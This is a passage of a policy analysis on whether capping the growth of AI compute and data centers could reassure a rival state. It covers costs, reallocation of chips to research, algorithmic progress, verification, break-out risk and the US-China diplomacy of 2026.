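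Wenger's argument also depends on how much new demand the spending creates. In the example above, if the higher spending enlarged the market from $100 billion to $160 billion, each company would keep $40 billion, and both would lose by cutting back. Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter was about 12 times that of a year earlier, and Amazon's cloud sales grew by 39 percent. Customers are clearly buying much more AI, though Wenger may be right that many firms use it badly.

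A cap adopted by one state would deliver only part of the benefit he describes. It would bind all the companies building in that country, so Amazon and Google could stop outbuilding each other there. They would still face foreign competitors, and Wenger concedes that nobody can slow down alone without losing ground. The Brussels Times calls a slowdown limited to American laboratories a "unilateral handicap". China couldn't quickly take over the whole market, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect its AI chip production to reach only 1 to 2 percent of America's in 2026. But companies in other countries could buy the chips that American firms gave up, much as building moved from Singapore to Johor.

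### Why an expensive cap is hard to keep

A cheap cap would do little to reassure a rival, but if a government adopts an expensive one, voters and companies will press it to abandon the promise. The pressure would grow even if the rule stayed the same, because the cost would rise, as it does from $33 billion to $99 billion in three years. A rival that expected the government to give in would give the promise little weight from the start.

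Companies that have already signed contracts would press hardest. Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of the third quarter, according to Fitzgerald. Anthropic has disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Its chief executive called for slower AI progress in September 2026, but a strict cap could leave the company paying for capacity it wasn't allowed to use.

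Some owners of existing data centers might support a cap, because scarcity would raise the prices they charge. If a cap left capacity 10 percent lower than it would have been and rents rose by 15 percent, owners as a group would collect 3.5 percent more rent than without the cap. Their customers would pay the higher rents unless they could switch to a foreign supplier. The government could take back some of the owners' gain by auctioning the right to install new capacity, and use the money to compensate developers whose projects it had stopped. Compensation would make the cap easier to keep but wouldn't reduce its cost to the country, so it needn't weaken the signal to a rival.

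### Chip producers, importers and would-be hubs

A country that makes chips can cap its own use and still sell chips abroad. According to Capital Economics, South Korea and Taiwan are among the few economies outside the United States and China that have gained much from AI so far, because they make the hardware. If South Korea capped its own data centers, its memory makers would lose little as long as foreign demand exceeded their output. They would lose far more from a US cap, which would restrict their customers. China is more exposed to its own cap, because Huawei sells mainly at home and would lose orders.

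A cap would reduce what a chip-importing country spends abroad. Axios reports that AI-related products made up 23 percent of American imports in 2025. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) links such investment booms to a lasting deterioration in the current account, which covers trade and income flows with other countries. A cap would ease that deterioration at first, but the country would lose later because there would be services it couldn't sell and tools its firms couldn't use. Capital Economics estimates that AI added only 0.1 to 0.2 percent to GDP in Britain and the euro area over the past year, so a cap there would cost little at present and probably wouldn't reassure anyone.

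A state that hopes to become a data-center hub has more to lose relative to its plans, because it attracts customers by building quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the United Arab Emirates first among ten countries for the value of a new data center, largely because big projects there take about 22 months. An 18-month delay would drop it to fourth. India, now fifth, would rise to second if it could build a year faster, but it would lose that chance under a cap. Developers can take their projects to another country, so a hub might lose long-term contracts even if the cap is short.

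Foreign companies often own the chips in a hub and take much of the profit home. A cap would therefore reduce the hub's GDP more than its residents' income. The hub would mainly lose construction work, tax revenue and the influence it gains from hosting other countries' computing equipment.

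## What can still advance under the cap

A state can accept all the losses a cap imposes and still race. Its researchers can find algorithms that get more out of the same chips. Its companies can move chips from serving customers to research and training, and its government can pool several companies' chips in one project. A cap on total growth allows all of this, and a rival who only counts data centers won't see it.

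### Moving chips from customers to research

Suppose a country has 10 million H100-equivalents and uses 2 million of them (20 percent) to research and train AI models, while the rest serve customers. Under a cap of 20 percent growth a year, the total rises to 12 million after one year. If the research share rises to 60 percent in the same year, researchers have 7.2 million, 3.6 times as many as before. The table compares this with 2.5-fold yearly growth and no cap.

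| Research compute (million H100-equivalents) | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, research share stays at 20% | 2.0 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 31.3 |
| 20% cap, research share stays at 20% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 20% cap, research share rises to 60% in year 1 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 10.4 |

In the first year, the capped country has more research compute than it would have had without the cap. But it can make this shift of chips to research only once. Afterwards its research compute grows by 20 percent a year again, and even giving researchers every remaining chip would increase their compute by only another two-thirds. By the third year, the country has a third of the research compute it would have had without a cap. A cap therefore does little at first to slow a state that is determined to race, but does much more if it lasts.

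Customers would notice a shift this large, because their compute would fall from 8 million to 4.8 million. At the rental prices used earlier for Blackwell data centers, the lost 3.2 million would have earned about $80 billion a year. Prices would rise and published revenue would fall, so Beijing could probably detect such a shift in the United States from company accounts. A smaller shift would be far less visible. If researchers received the whole 2 million that the cap allows the country to add, their compute would double without taking any chips from customers.

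### One project from several companies

Laboratories can pool their compute to make the country's largest AI project bigger without changing the national total. Based on Epoch AI's figures for 2025, a laboratory that merged OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could have had up to 2.3 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. Merging would also have avoided many duplicate experiments.

In one ending of the AI 2027 scenario, the American president uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to move most of the trailing laboratories' compute to the leader. A real merger would go less smoothly because the companies use different chips and software, their data centers are far apart, and some researchers would leave. It would also be hard to hide, since thousands of employees would know. A government could pool a smaller amount of compute more quietly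 by renting computing time from each company.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same result a year later. With a threefold yearly gain, a model that took 300,000 chips to train last year would take 100,000 now. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that leading companies regularly find algorithmic improvements, many of about 1.2-fold, some twofold, and a very few tenfold.

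Estimates of the combined yearly gain vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, from a 2024 study. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works backwards from the growth in METR's time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The paper subtracts the growth explained by more training compute and attributes the rest to algorithms.

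*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates. The main one tracks how much compute a finished model needs to reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a more direct check for models that match earlier ones with less training compute.

| Source | Central estimate of yearly gain | Range |
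|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Not given | 2 to 6 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 1.9 to 37 times |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 1.5 to 7.5 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 10 times | 2 to 400 times |

The last estimate deserves the least weight, because it rests on a handful of models and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. The others are compatible with a gain of roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times a year. At the lower figure, a country with a 20 percent cap could still triple its effective compute each year, because 1.20 × 2.5 = 3. Without the cap, effective compute would grow about sixfold. This comparison assumes that algorithms would improve as fast under the cap as without it, which is the main point in dispute.

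### Whether better algorithms need more compute

An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain. They took a small modern model, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Others described in the literature added less than another tenfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

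They then trained models of different sizes to see whether some improvements matter more at larger scale. The most important was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. At the scale of the largest models of 2017, the gap would have been about 77 times. They estimate that the switch to the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data account for 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

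If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the seemingly steady progress in algorithms came from running a few good ideas on ever more chips, so a cap would slow algorithmic progress as well as hardware growth. However, their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate a long way. They also studied the initial training of language models, and companies now make large gains in later stages. A capped country can also still give its biggest projects more chips for a while by diverting them from serving customers.

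Researchers also need compute to discover improvements, because they have to test their ideas. In one version of their forecast, Whitfill and his co-authors assume that final training takes only a tenth of a laboratory's research compute, following an Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. Most of the rest goes to experiments. A laboratory short of chips would have to run fewer or smaller experiments, and small experiments would miss improvements that help only at large scale.

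### How long a slowdown would delay AI

Whitfill and colleagues turn this dependence into a forecast. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve as researchers run more experiments, though each new idea is harder to find than the last. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, then

growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in research compute.

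Here γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute, λ how much additional experiments speed up discovery, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth rates are logarithmic, so halving the growth rate of something that rises fourfold a year makes it rise twofold a year. Because γ, λ and β are constants, halving the growth rate of research compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

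To test whether γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family were trained in nearly the same way. They estimated γ at about 0.45, which means doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37 percent. One common slope fitted the data well, but the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and two families are weak evidence for a rule about all of AI.

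They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, which implied that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. Systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and systems that complete them 80 percent of the time would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the levelling-off is real, the delays get longer, and systems that complete week-long tasks half the time would arrive seven years late instead of two.

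These dates are probably already too far in the future, because Whitfill and his co-authors used a time horizon that doubled every seven months, whereas Tadepalli uses METR's doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023. The faster growth is also some evidence against the rule itself, unless growth in research compute sped up by as much.

The same equations can give a rough estimate of a growth cap's effect. Suppose research compute would grow 2.5-fold a year without a cap and 20 percent a year with one, while the research share stays the same. The cap's effect would then depend on what drives algorithmic progress.

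| What drives better algorithms | Pace of progress compared with no cap | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute alone | 20% | 22 months |
| Compute and research staff, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year | 36% | 12 months |
| Neither, so gains continue at 2.5-fold a year | 60% | 7 months |

Without the cap, the horizon would double in a little over four months. The middle row uses the weights for compute and staff that Whitfill and colleagues take from earlier work on OpenAI. This row is the most plausible of the three, since laboratories evidently need both compute and staff. But it leaves out the possibility that AI systems take over the work of research staff.

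Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, examines whether AI systems that do AI research could still make progress accelerate if compute and human staff were both held fixed. In his model they can if two conditions hold. First, AI efficiency must improve fast enough that each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the research the same chips can do. He divides the yearly logarithmic growth of efficiency by that of research staff and gets 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52.

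Second, AI must take over research tasks fast enough that the work only humans can do doesn't hold up the rest. His central estimate for this condition is 3.45, well above 1, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of his simulations, but he warns against reading this as a probability, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence. Efficiency alone accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty, so better data on it would do the most to settle the matter.

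Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments and training. Whitfill and his co-authors assume instead that experimental compute is the only bottleneck, which rules out self-sustaining acceleration from the start. A cap would slow AI progress a great deal if experiments continue to need a lot of compute, but if they turn out to need little, even a total freeze on new chips might not stop progress from speeding up.

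### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The same chips can serve customers or train the next model, so a government could limit how companies use their compute instead of how much they have. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that leading American AI companies devote at least 70 percent of their compute to serving outside customers and 25 percent to safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

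Much research improves both safety and capability, and a regulator would struggle to separate the two. Requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code is meant to solve this problem, because a company that used the safety share to improve its models would pay the full cost and give the benefit to its competitors. The project suggests starting the safety share at about 5 percent and raising it once auditors have seen how well the rule works. It assumes in its forecasts that some capability gains would leak out of safety research anyway, equivalent to another 5 percent of compute.

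The next table applies these shares to all the chips in the country with 10 million H100-equivalents, though the actual proposal covers only leading AI companies.

| Rule | Total compute after one year | Most that capability research could use |
|---|---|---|
| 20% growth cap | 12 million | 12 million |
| Minimum shares of 70% and 25% | 25 million | 1.25 million |
| Both | 12 million | 0.6 million |

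Minimum shares limit capability research, the use that a rival fears, far more tightly than a growth cap does. They would also better distinguish a commercially minded state from one seeking dominance. The commercial state could keep building and selling, so it would lose little, while the other would lose most of the compute it wanted. However, the restriction weakens as total compute grows. With 2.5-fold growth, capability research would have 3.1 million H100-equivalents after two years, more than the 2 million it started with. Adding a growth cap would prevent this.

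Compliance is difficult to check. The AI Futures Project would place auditors inside the companies, with about as much access as employees, and protect whistleblowers. It thinks this would be enough within the United States. China would have to trust auditors that the United States had approved, or send its own. The project expects an international version to need equipment such as network taps, which record the traffic between chips.

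Such checks could be demanding. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips, at least at first. They would also prohibit any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored buildings. Because models keep improving even when training compute stays the same, they would restrict research too, and inspectors would enforce those restrictions partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists the difficulty of verifying limits on algorithmic research among the reasons a long halt would be hard to sustain.

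Outside customers could also help a company get around the rule, for example by using its models to generate training data and selling the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' records. A rival country would worry more about who the customers are. A defence ministry that rented half of a company's chips would presumably count as an outside customer, so a rule meant to reassure the rival would have to exclude government use or require separate reporting of it.

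### The case against limiting data centers

The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that governments should redirect dangerous research without restricting construction. Its August 2026 report responds to more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies who asked the American government to prepare ways to pace automated AI research. IFP would have experts decide in advance which research activities pose severe risks and at what level. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to serving customers, developing new applications or safety work.

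On this view, a ban on data centers is poorly targeted because it would slow dangerous research but also deprive hospitals, businesses and safety researchers of computing. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay from June 2026, reaches a similar conclusion. It recommends a hard limit on the compute each company uses for research, with a rising tax below the limit and a separate cap on individual training runs.

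This argument is good for a government worried about its own laboratories. It is weaker for one trying to reassure a rival, because outsiders can observe construction much more easily than how chips are used. The rival would often have a year's warning if a state broke a limit on construction, but might have none if it broke a limit on use, because a company can switch a chip from one task to another in hours.

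IFP recognises that states would need stronger ways to check each other. It proposes a consortium to develop verification technology and a data center whose use outsiders could fully verify. But it would let companies choose whether to publish how they divide their compute, which is what a rival would want to know. It also recommends ensuring that America can build enough data centers and power plants, and tightening chip controls to extend the American lead. Whatever their merits for the United States, these measures would look to Beijing like preparation for a race.

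Until such technology exists, a cap on building is the better signal, though the blunter policy. A state could add minimum shares later, as inspectors gain access.

### Break-out from a long slowdown

A country under a cap can also build up capacity to switch on all at once later. Suppose its computing capacity grows by 20 percent a year for three years, from 10 million running H100-equivalents to 17.3 million. If the cap counts only running chips, the country can put another 10 million in storage and prepare buildings and power for them. If it then left the agreement, it could have 27.3 million running within months, an increase of 58 percent. After seeing three years of restraint, its rival would face a larger expansion than in any of those years.

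Better algorithms would make the jump larger. If they improved 2.5-fold in each of those years, a chip switched on at the end could do as much training as almost 16 could at the start. Some methods that researchers had tested only in small experiments might also show their full benefit for the first time. Carlsmith calls such build-ups "overhangs" and worries that society won't have adapted when they are released. The AI Futures Project uses "dry tinder" for compute that an agreement keeps out of capability research. Its own minimum shares would produce a lot of dry tinder, because they would restrict only how compute is used while the total could keep growing.

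How quickly a state can break out depends on what it has prepared. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a laboratory can rent small amounts of compute almost immediately but needs about half a year to buy up to $1 billion of chips. A new data center takes one to two years, a very large data center or a power plant takes two to three, and a new chip factory takes four to five. A country's order would be far larger than $1 billion and would have to compete with other buyers, so half a year is optimistic for a state that has not stockpiled chips.

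| What the state has in reserve | Approximate time to use it | Feature of a cap that reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that serve customers | Hours to days | A minimum share for customers, with inspectors |
| Delivered chips that aren't running | Weeks to months | Counting every delivered chip |
| Chips made for export | Weeks to months | Prompt reporting and shipment |
| Finished sites without chips | Half a year or more | A limit on completed capacity as well as chips |
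| Unused power at running sites | Half a year or more | Counting contracted power, not just consumption |
| No chips, sites or power | One to three years | None needed |

Limiting construction as well as chips does the most to slow a break-out, because a state with nothing in reserve needs at least a year to expand substantially. But that state also can't recover quickly if its rival cheats, so it will want some reserve. Two governments could allow each other the same small reserve, such as enough empty powered space for three months of permitted growth.

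If a cap ends on a known date, with the permitted growth rate jumping from 20 percent to no limit, companies will order chips and prepare sites in advance to be ready that day. If the limit instead rises in steps, say to 40 percent and then 80, companies can spread that demand over several years, and the rival has time to respond before the next step.

### How much a rival can conclude

Slower growth in computing capacity is better evidence of how much AI a state will be able to run in several years than of how good its best model will be next year. For the first year or two, a state can offset a 20 percent cap by giving researchers a larger share of its chips, and its algorithms will keep improving. The country's total computing capacity should therefore give little reassurance to a rival that fears a sudden breakthrough.

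The cap is better evidence of restraint if the rival fears that a state will use millions of AI workers to outproduce the rival's scientists and armed forces. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more copies, but reallocation can't give a state more chips than it has. After three years, the example country would have 17.3 million H100-equivalents instead of the roughly 156 million it would have at 2.5-fold annual growth. Even if shortages would have limited it to half of that 156 million, the cap would leave it with less than a quarter of the hardware it could otherwise have used to dominate its rival.

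## Committing alone, in exchange or by agreement

A government can cap its AI compute without waiting for anyone else, offer a short-term cap and renew it only if its rival responds, or negotiate a limit that binds both countries.

| Route | What the state risks | What someone has to check | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap alone | Part of its lead, with nothing in return | The rival checks the cap, and the state watches the rival's progress | The government or its successor lifts it |
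| Short cap, renewed if the rival responds | One term's growth | Each side checks the other's visible building | It lapses unless the state renews it |
| Negotiated limit | Its security, if the rival cheats unnoticed | Both countries' total compute, including hidden chips | It expires, or one side withdraws or breaks it |

### Capping alone

A unilateral cap is the quickest to adopt, because the two governments don't have to agree on a unit, a baseline or inspectors, but the rival may keep building. The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could still take this risk and slow down first. China might follow, since it also wants AI to develop safely. If it didn't, its companies would still have weaker American models to distill and fewer American algorithms to copy. American companies could meanwhile improve their defences against theft, and the United States could speed up again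 if China was about to overtake it.

The project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. It starts from an American lead of four to eight months and lengthens this because much of China's progress relies on American models and algorithms. It shows no calculation, but the estimate implies that China would slow to between one-third and two-thirds of its usual pace, since at its usual pace it would close the gap in four to eight months.

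That is a large slowdown, and dependence on American models may not cause it. Until China caught up, its companies could keep distilling the better American models unless someone cut off their access. They would miss only the algorithms that Americans would have discovered during the halt. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might buy around six months, about what one would expect if China didn't slow down at all. Six months to a year seems a reasonable range for a full halt.

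A growth cap would use up the lead more slowly. Under the middle estimate given earlier, a 20 percent cap would slow American AI progress to about 36 percent of its uncapped pace. If China kept up its full pace, it would close a six-month gap in about nine months, because 6 / (1 − 0.36) = 9.4. At half its usual pace, it would need about three and a half years. The United States could lengthen either period by moving chips from serving customers to research.

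China would also take longer to match American hardware than to match American models. If the United States froze its stock at 15 million H100-equivalents and China's grew 2.5-fold a year from 2.8 million, China would catch up in about 22 months. China probably couldn't get chips that quickly.

A government that caps alone should say in advance what would lead it to lift the cap. If Washington promised to speed up whenever China came close to catching up, Beijing would reasonably conclude that Washington meant to stay ahead. A condition based on how much China builds would be less provocative than one based on the size of the American lead, and easier for both sides to check.

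### A short cap that the rival can extend

A state can limit its risk by promising restraint for a fixed term and asking its rival to match it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now favours a similar approach in which the United States would regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, according to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

The Soviet Union committed alone when it stopped nuclear testing on 6 August 1985, initially for five months. Its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered to continue the pause if the United States stopped testing too. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda and kept testing. Gorbachev extended the pause several times anyway, which gave the United States little reason to reciprocate, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. But the pause did bring some openness. In 1986 Soviet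 scientists let an American environmental group set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site.

A similar offer worked in 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its surface ships. Gorbachev announced comparable cuts eight days later. Neither side inspected the other's cuts, and outsiders still can't tell how fully Russia carried out its share. In 1985 the Americans had wanted to go on testing, but in 1991 both governments had reason to want these weapons gone, since the Soviet Union was breaking up and its warheads were scattered across several republics.

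These cases suggest that a short cap is most likely to draw a response when the rival already sees some benefit in slowing down. If the rival doesn't respond, the state loses one term's growth. A country that grew its computing capacity by 20 percent for a year instead of 2.5-fold, and then resumed its old pace, would be about ten months behind where it would have been. The United States could do this once and still have more compute than China, but it could lose that lead if it extended the cap several times without a response.

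The cap also has to last long enough for the rival to notice the slowdown, debate it and reply. A three-month cap on chips would end before anyone abroad could measure it. A limit on new construction can be shorter, because analysts can see within months how much ground developers have cleared.

### A negotiated limit

An agreement can last much longer than a cap one country adopts alone, because neither side falls behind the other by complying. The AI Futures Project thinks international agreements could slow AI for years and potentially decades, compared with about a year for the United States alone. Scher and his co-authors are less confident about an agreement between only the United States and China. They expect the next closest country to catch up, probably within a couple of years, unless the two make others comply as well.

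Under an agreement, the two governments would have to verify much more than if they acted alone or in exchange, because each would decide how little to build based on the other's total compute, including any hidden chips. A treaty would also need the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate. A president could make a political agreement without the Senate, but the next president could drop it, as Donald Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

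Agreements seldom last as long as their designers hope. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* cites the nuclear treaties START and New START, which together held for decades before Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. When an agreement on AI ended, each country might have far more capacity ready to switch on than it had when the agreement began. The parties therefore need to plan for the agreement's end from the outset, with notice periods and limits on unused capacity.

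### Four proposals to limit compute

Several people have proposed limits on compute, though none of them mainly to convince a rival that a state isn't seeking dominance.

| Proposal | What it limits | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Wenger | Gigawatts of data centers added by the United States and China | Delay superintelligence |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Yearly growth in the production of compute and robots | Gain time to make AI safe and spread its benefits |
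| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Size of training runs, and where owners may keep chips | Prevent superintelligence until it is safe |
| Senator Sanders | Construction of AI data centers in the United States | Protect workers, consumers and communities |

Albert Wenger's proposal in Continuations is the simplest. He would verify compliance with methods from nuclear agreements. Governments would declare their large data centers, account for processors and memory as inspectors now account for uranium, and admit inspectors at short notice. He thinks data centers of a gigawatt or more are easier to find than enrichment plants, which is probably true, but smaller sites would be much harder to find. He expects China to use the time to build up demand at home and the United States to use it to fix its energy policy. He also thinks a deal would "reset" relations between the two countries,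 so reassurance would be a secondary benefit.

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, sets out a much more detailed plan. It describes what the group thinks governments should do, rather than what it expects them to do. In the scenario, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move almost all of them into data centers that both can inspect. The two countries then raise the permitted capability of AI at the same time and rate.

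The plan limits compute growth only loosely. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes a limit of fourfold yearly growth in the production of compute and robots. Rodriguez and Cox describe a limit of one doubling a year, but they probably mean growth of the whole economy. The world's stock of compute has recently grown by about 3.3-fold a year, so a fourfold limit wouldn't constrain anyone today. The limit is meant for a world where AI systems and robots can build factories far faster than people do now.

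The scenario also caps the United States at 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. If that is a limit on the total stock, it is more than 300 times the American stock at the end of 2025, which would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year to reach it. Plan A relies mainly on inspections and on slowing algorithmic improvement. One participant in a discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario suggested the reverse, "Plan A*", in which governments would heavily restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms improve. This is much closer to a growth cap. He thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, but he gave no calculation.

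Plan A could still reassure a rival, because each country would know what the other was doing with its chips. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The missing 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The estimate assumes that both governments cooperate and open their chipmakers' customer records, so it is a poor guide to how many chips outsiders could find today. Processors for home computers would mostly stay outside the system. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan would limit or redesign them only if production was heading for about twice its current level.

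The two countries would each place data centers where the other could destroy them, to discourage either side from leaving the deal. Kokotajlo wants the parties to destroy the data centers built under the deal if it collapses, so that nobody starts a race with a larger stock than before. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that vulnerable data centers could tempt a government to strike first or to act on a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence depends partly on weapons that would survive a first strike, and these data centers would not survive one.

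*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the related criticism that the scenario has no agreed procedure for settling disputes short of destroying both countries' data centers. In one episode, the American president and Xi Jinping settle a dispute over a new training method by bargaining and threatening each other. One of the scenario's authors replied that this would still be better than no deal and that the project would welcome a better procedure. But a government would want to know the procedure before it put so much of its economy within a rival's reach. Kokotajlo and his colleagues themselves put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent.

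The draft agreement by Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Grok 4's training run used about 5×10²⁶ operations, 500 times the proposed limit. The draft's article on chip production would have governments track new chips, which If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* explains is feasible because there are few suppliers. Tracking chips would not limit how many a country has. The draft would give the United States and China strong assurance about each other's projects, but it would require far greater sacrifices than a growth cap. Scher and his colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead.

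Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new AI data centers in December 2025, and he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for one in March 2026. Their reasons are domestic, including jobs, electricity bills and the power of technology companies. Once projects already under construction were finished, a moratorium would slow the growth of American computing capacity more than any cap discussed here. That would give Beijing some protection, but Beijing would see the moratorium mainly as a sign that American voters dislike data centers.

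### What Washington and Beijing have said

By December 2026, neither government had offered to limit its own compute. President Trump said at the United Nations in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). He has also threatened to tax data centers built abroad, which would push more construction into the United States.

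Xi visited Washington later that week. He said the two countries should keep AI under human control and work together against its misuse, rather than guard against each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official statements from both capitals, which are nearly identical. In them, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions a limit on chips, data centers or training.

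CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump ruled out a slowdown as Xi left. Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. He put the American lead at a year or more. Beijing had been just as dismissive of Dario Amodei's call to pace AI earlier that month.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Days earlier, Washington had tightened controls on foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese summary of the meeting mentioned AI chips. Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, but told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules.

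The most concrete result was an unwritten agreement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This limits how a military uses AI but not how much compute a country has, and a rival would struggle to verify it.

More talks are likely. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A domestic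 limit could become more likely because the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and at least one Democratic representative wants to pause advanced AI development. However, an analyst quoted by CNA expects relations with China to become more confrontational once the new Congress meets.

### Why each might refuse

China's main weakness in AI is its supply of chips, and its great advantage is electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* lists power plants and transformers among the many things China makes more of. A ceiling adopted now would fix China's compute at a low level just as its chip factories were expanding. If China learned to make enough advanced chips, it could power them faster than the United States could power its own. A limit in gigawatts would be particularly unattractive to China because it would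 restrict the input the country has in abundance, and Chinese chips do less work per gigawatt.

China also has little reason to trust that an American cap would last. The US government has repeatedly revised its chip controls, and Congress is considering a bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. One analyst told CNA that Chinese officials see an internal fight in the American government and don't know whom to talk to. Inspections would open China's most sensitive buildings to the country that is trying to limit its chip supply.

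Supporters of a deal think China has a reason to accept because, as Astral Codex Ten puts it, China is losing the race and an enforced tie would be an improvement. One of the scenario's authors concedes that this depends on China believing both that it will fall behind and that the gap will be dangerous. A confident Chinese government may not believe either.

American leaders have the opposite reason to refuse. Trump thinks the United States is well ahead, so he believes a slowdown would help China. Building quickly also helps keep investment at home. The Carnegie Endowment calculates that if American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from the top two in its ranking of places to build data centers to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A cap that postponed projects might also make the United States less attractive to developers who were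 free to build elsewhere.

These reasons could weaken if both governments came to fear AI more than each other. A serious accident or a change in the balance between them could have that effect. The country that expects to lose a race has more reason to stop it, but by then the country that expects to win may have lost interest in stopping it.

### Looking for a ratio both could accept

The United States has about 5.4 times as much AI compute as China, with 15 million H100-equivalents to China's 2.8 million. Washington wants this ratio to be high and Beijing wants it to be low, so each will compare any proposed ratio with the one it expects if there is no deal.

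If Washington and Beijing both expect R to reach 8 without a deal, no agreed ratio can improve both positions, because any gain for one is a loss for the other. If Washington fears that R will fall to 4 and Beijing fears that it will rise to 10, any ratio in between would suit both. But at present both governments seem optimistic about how they would fare without a deal. If Washington expects 10 and Beijing expects 4, each would reject every ratio the other could accept.

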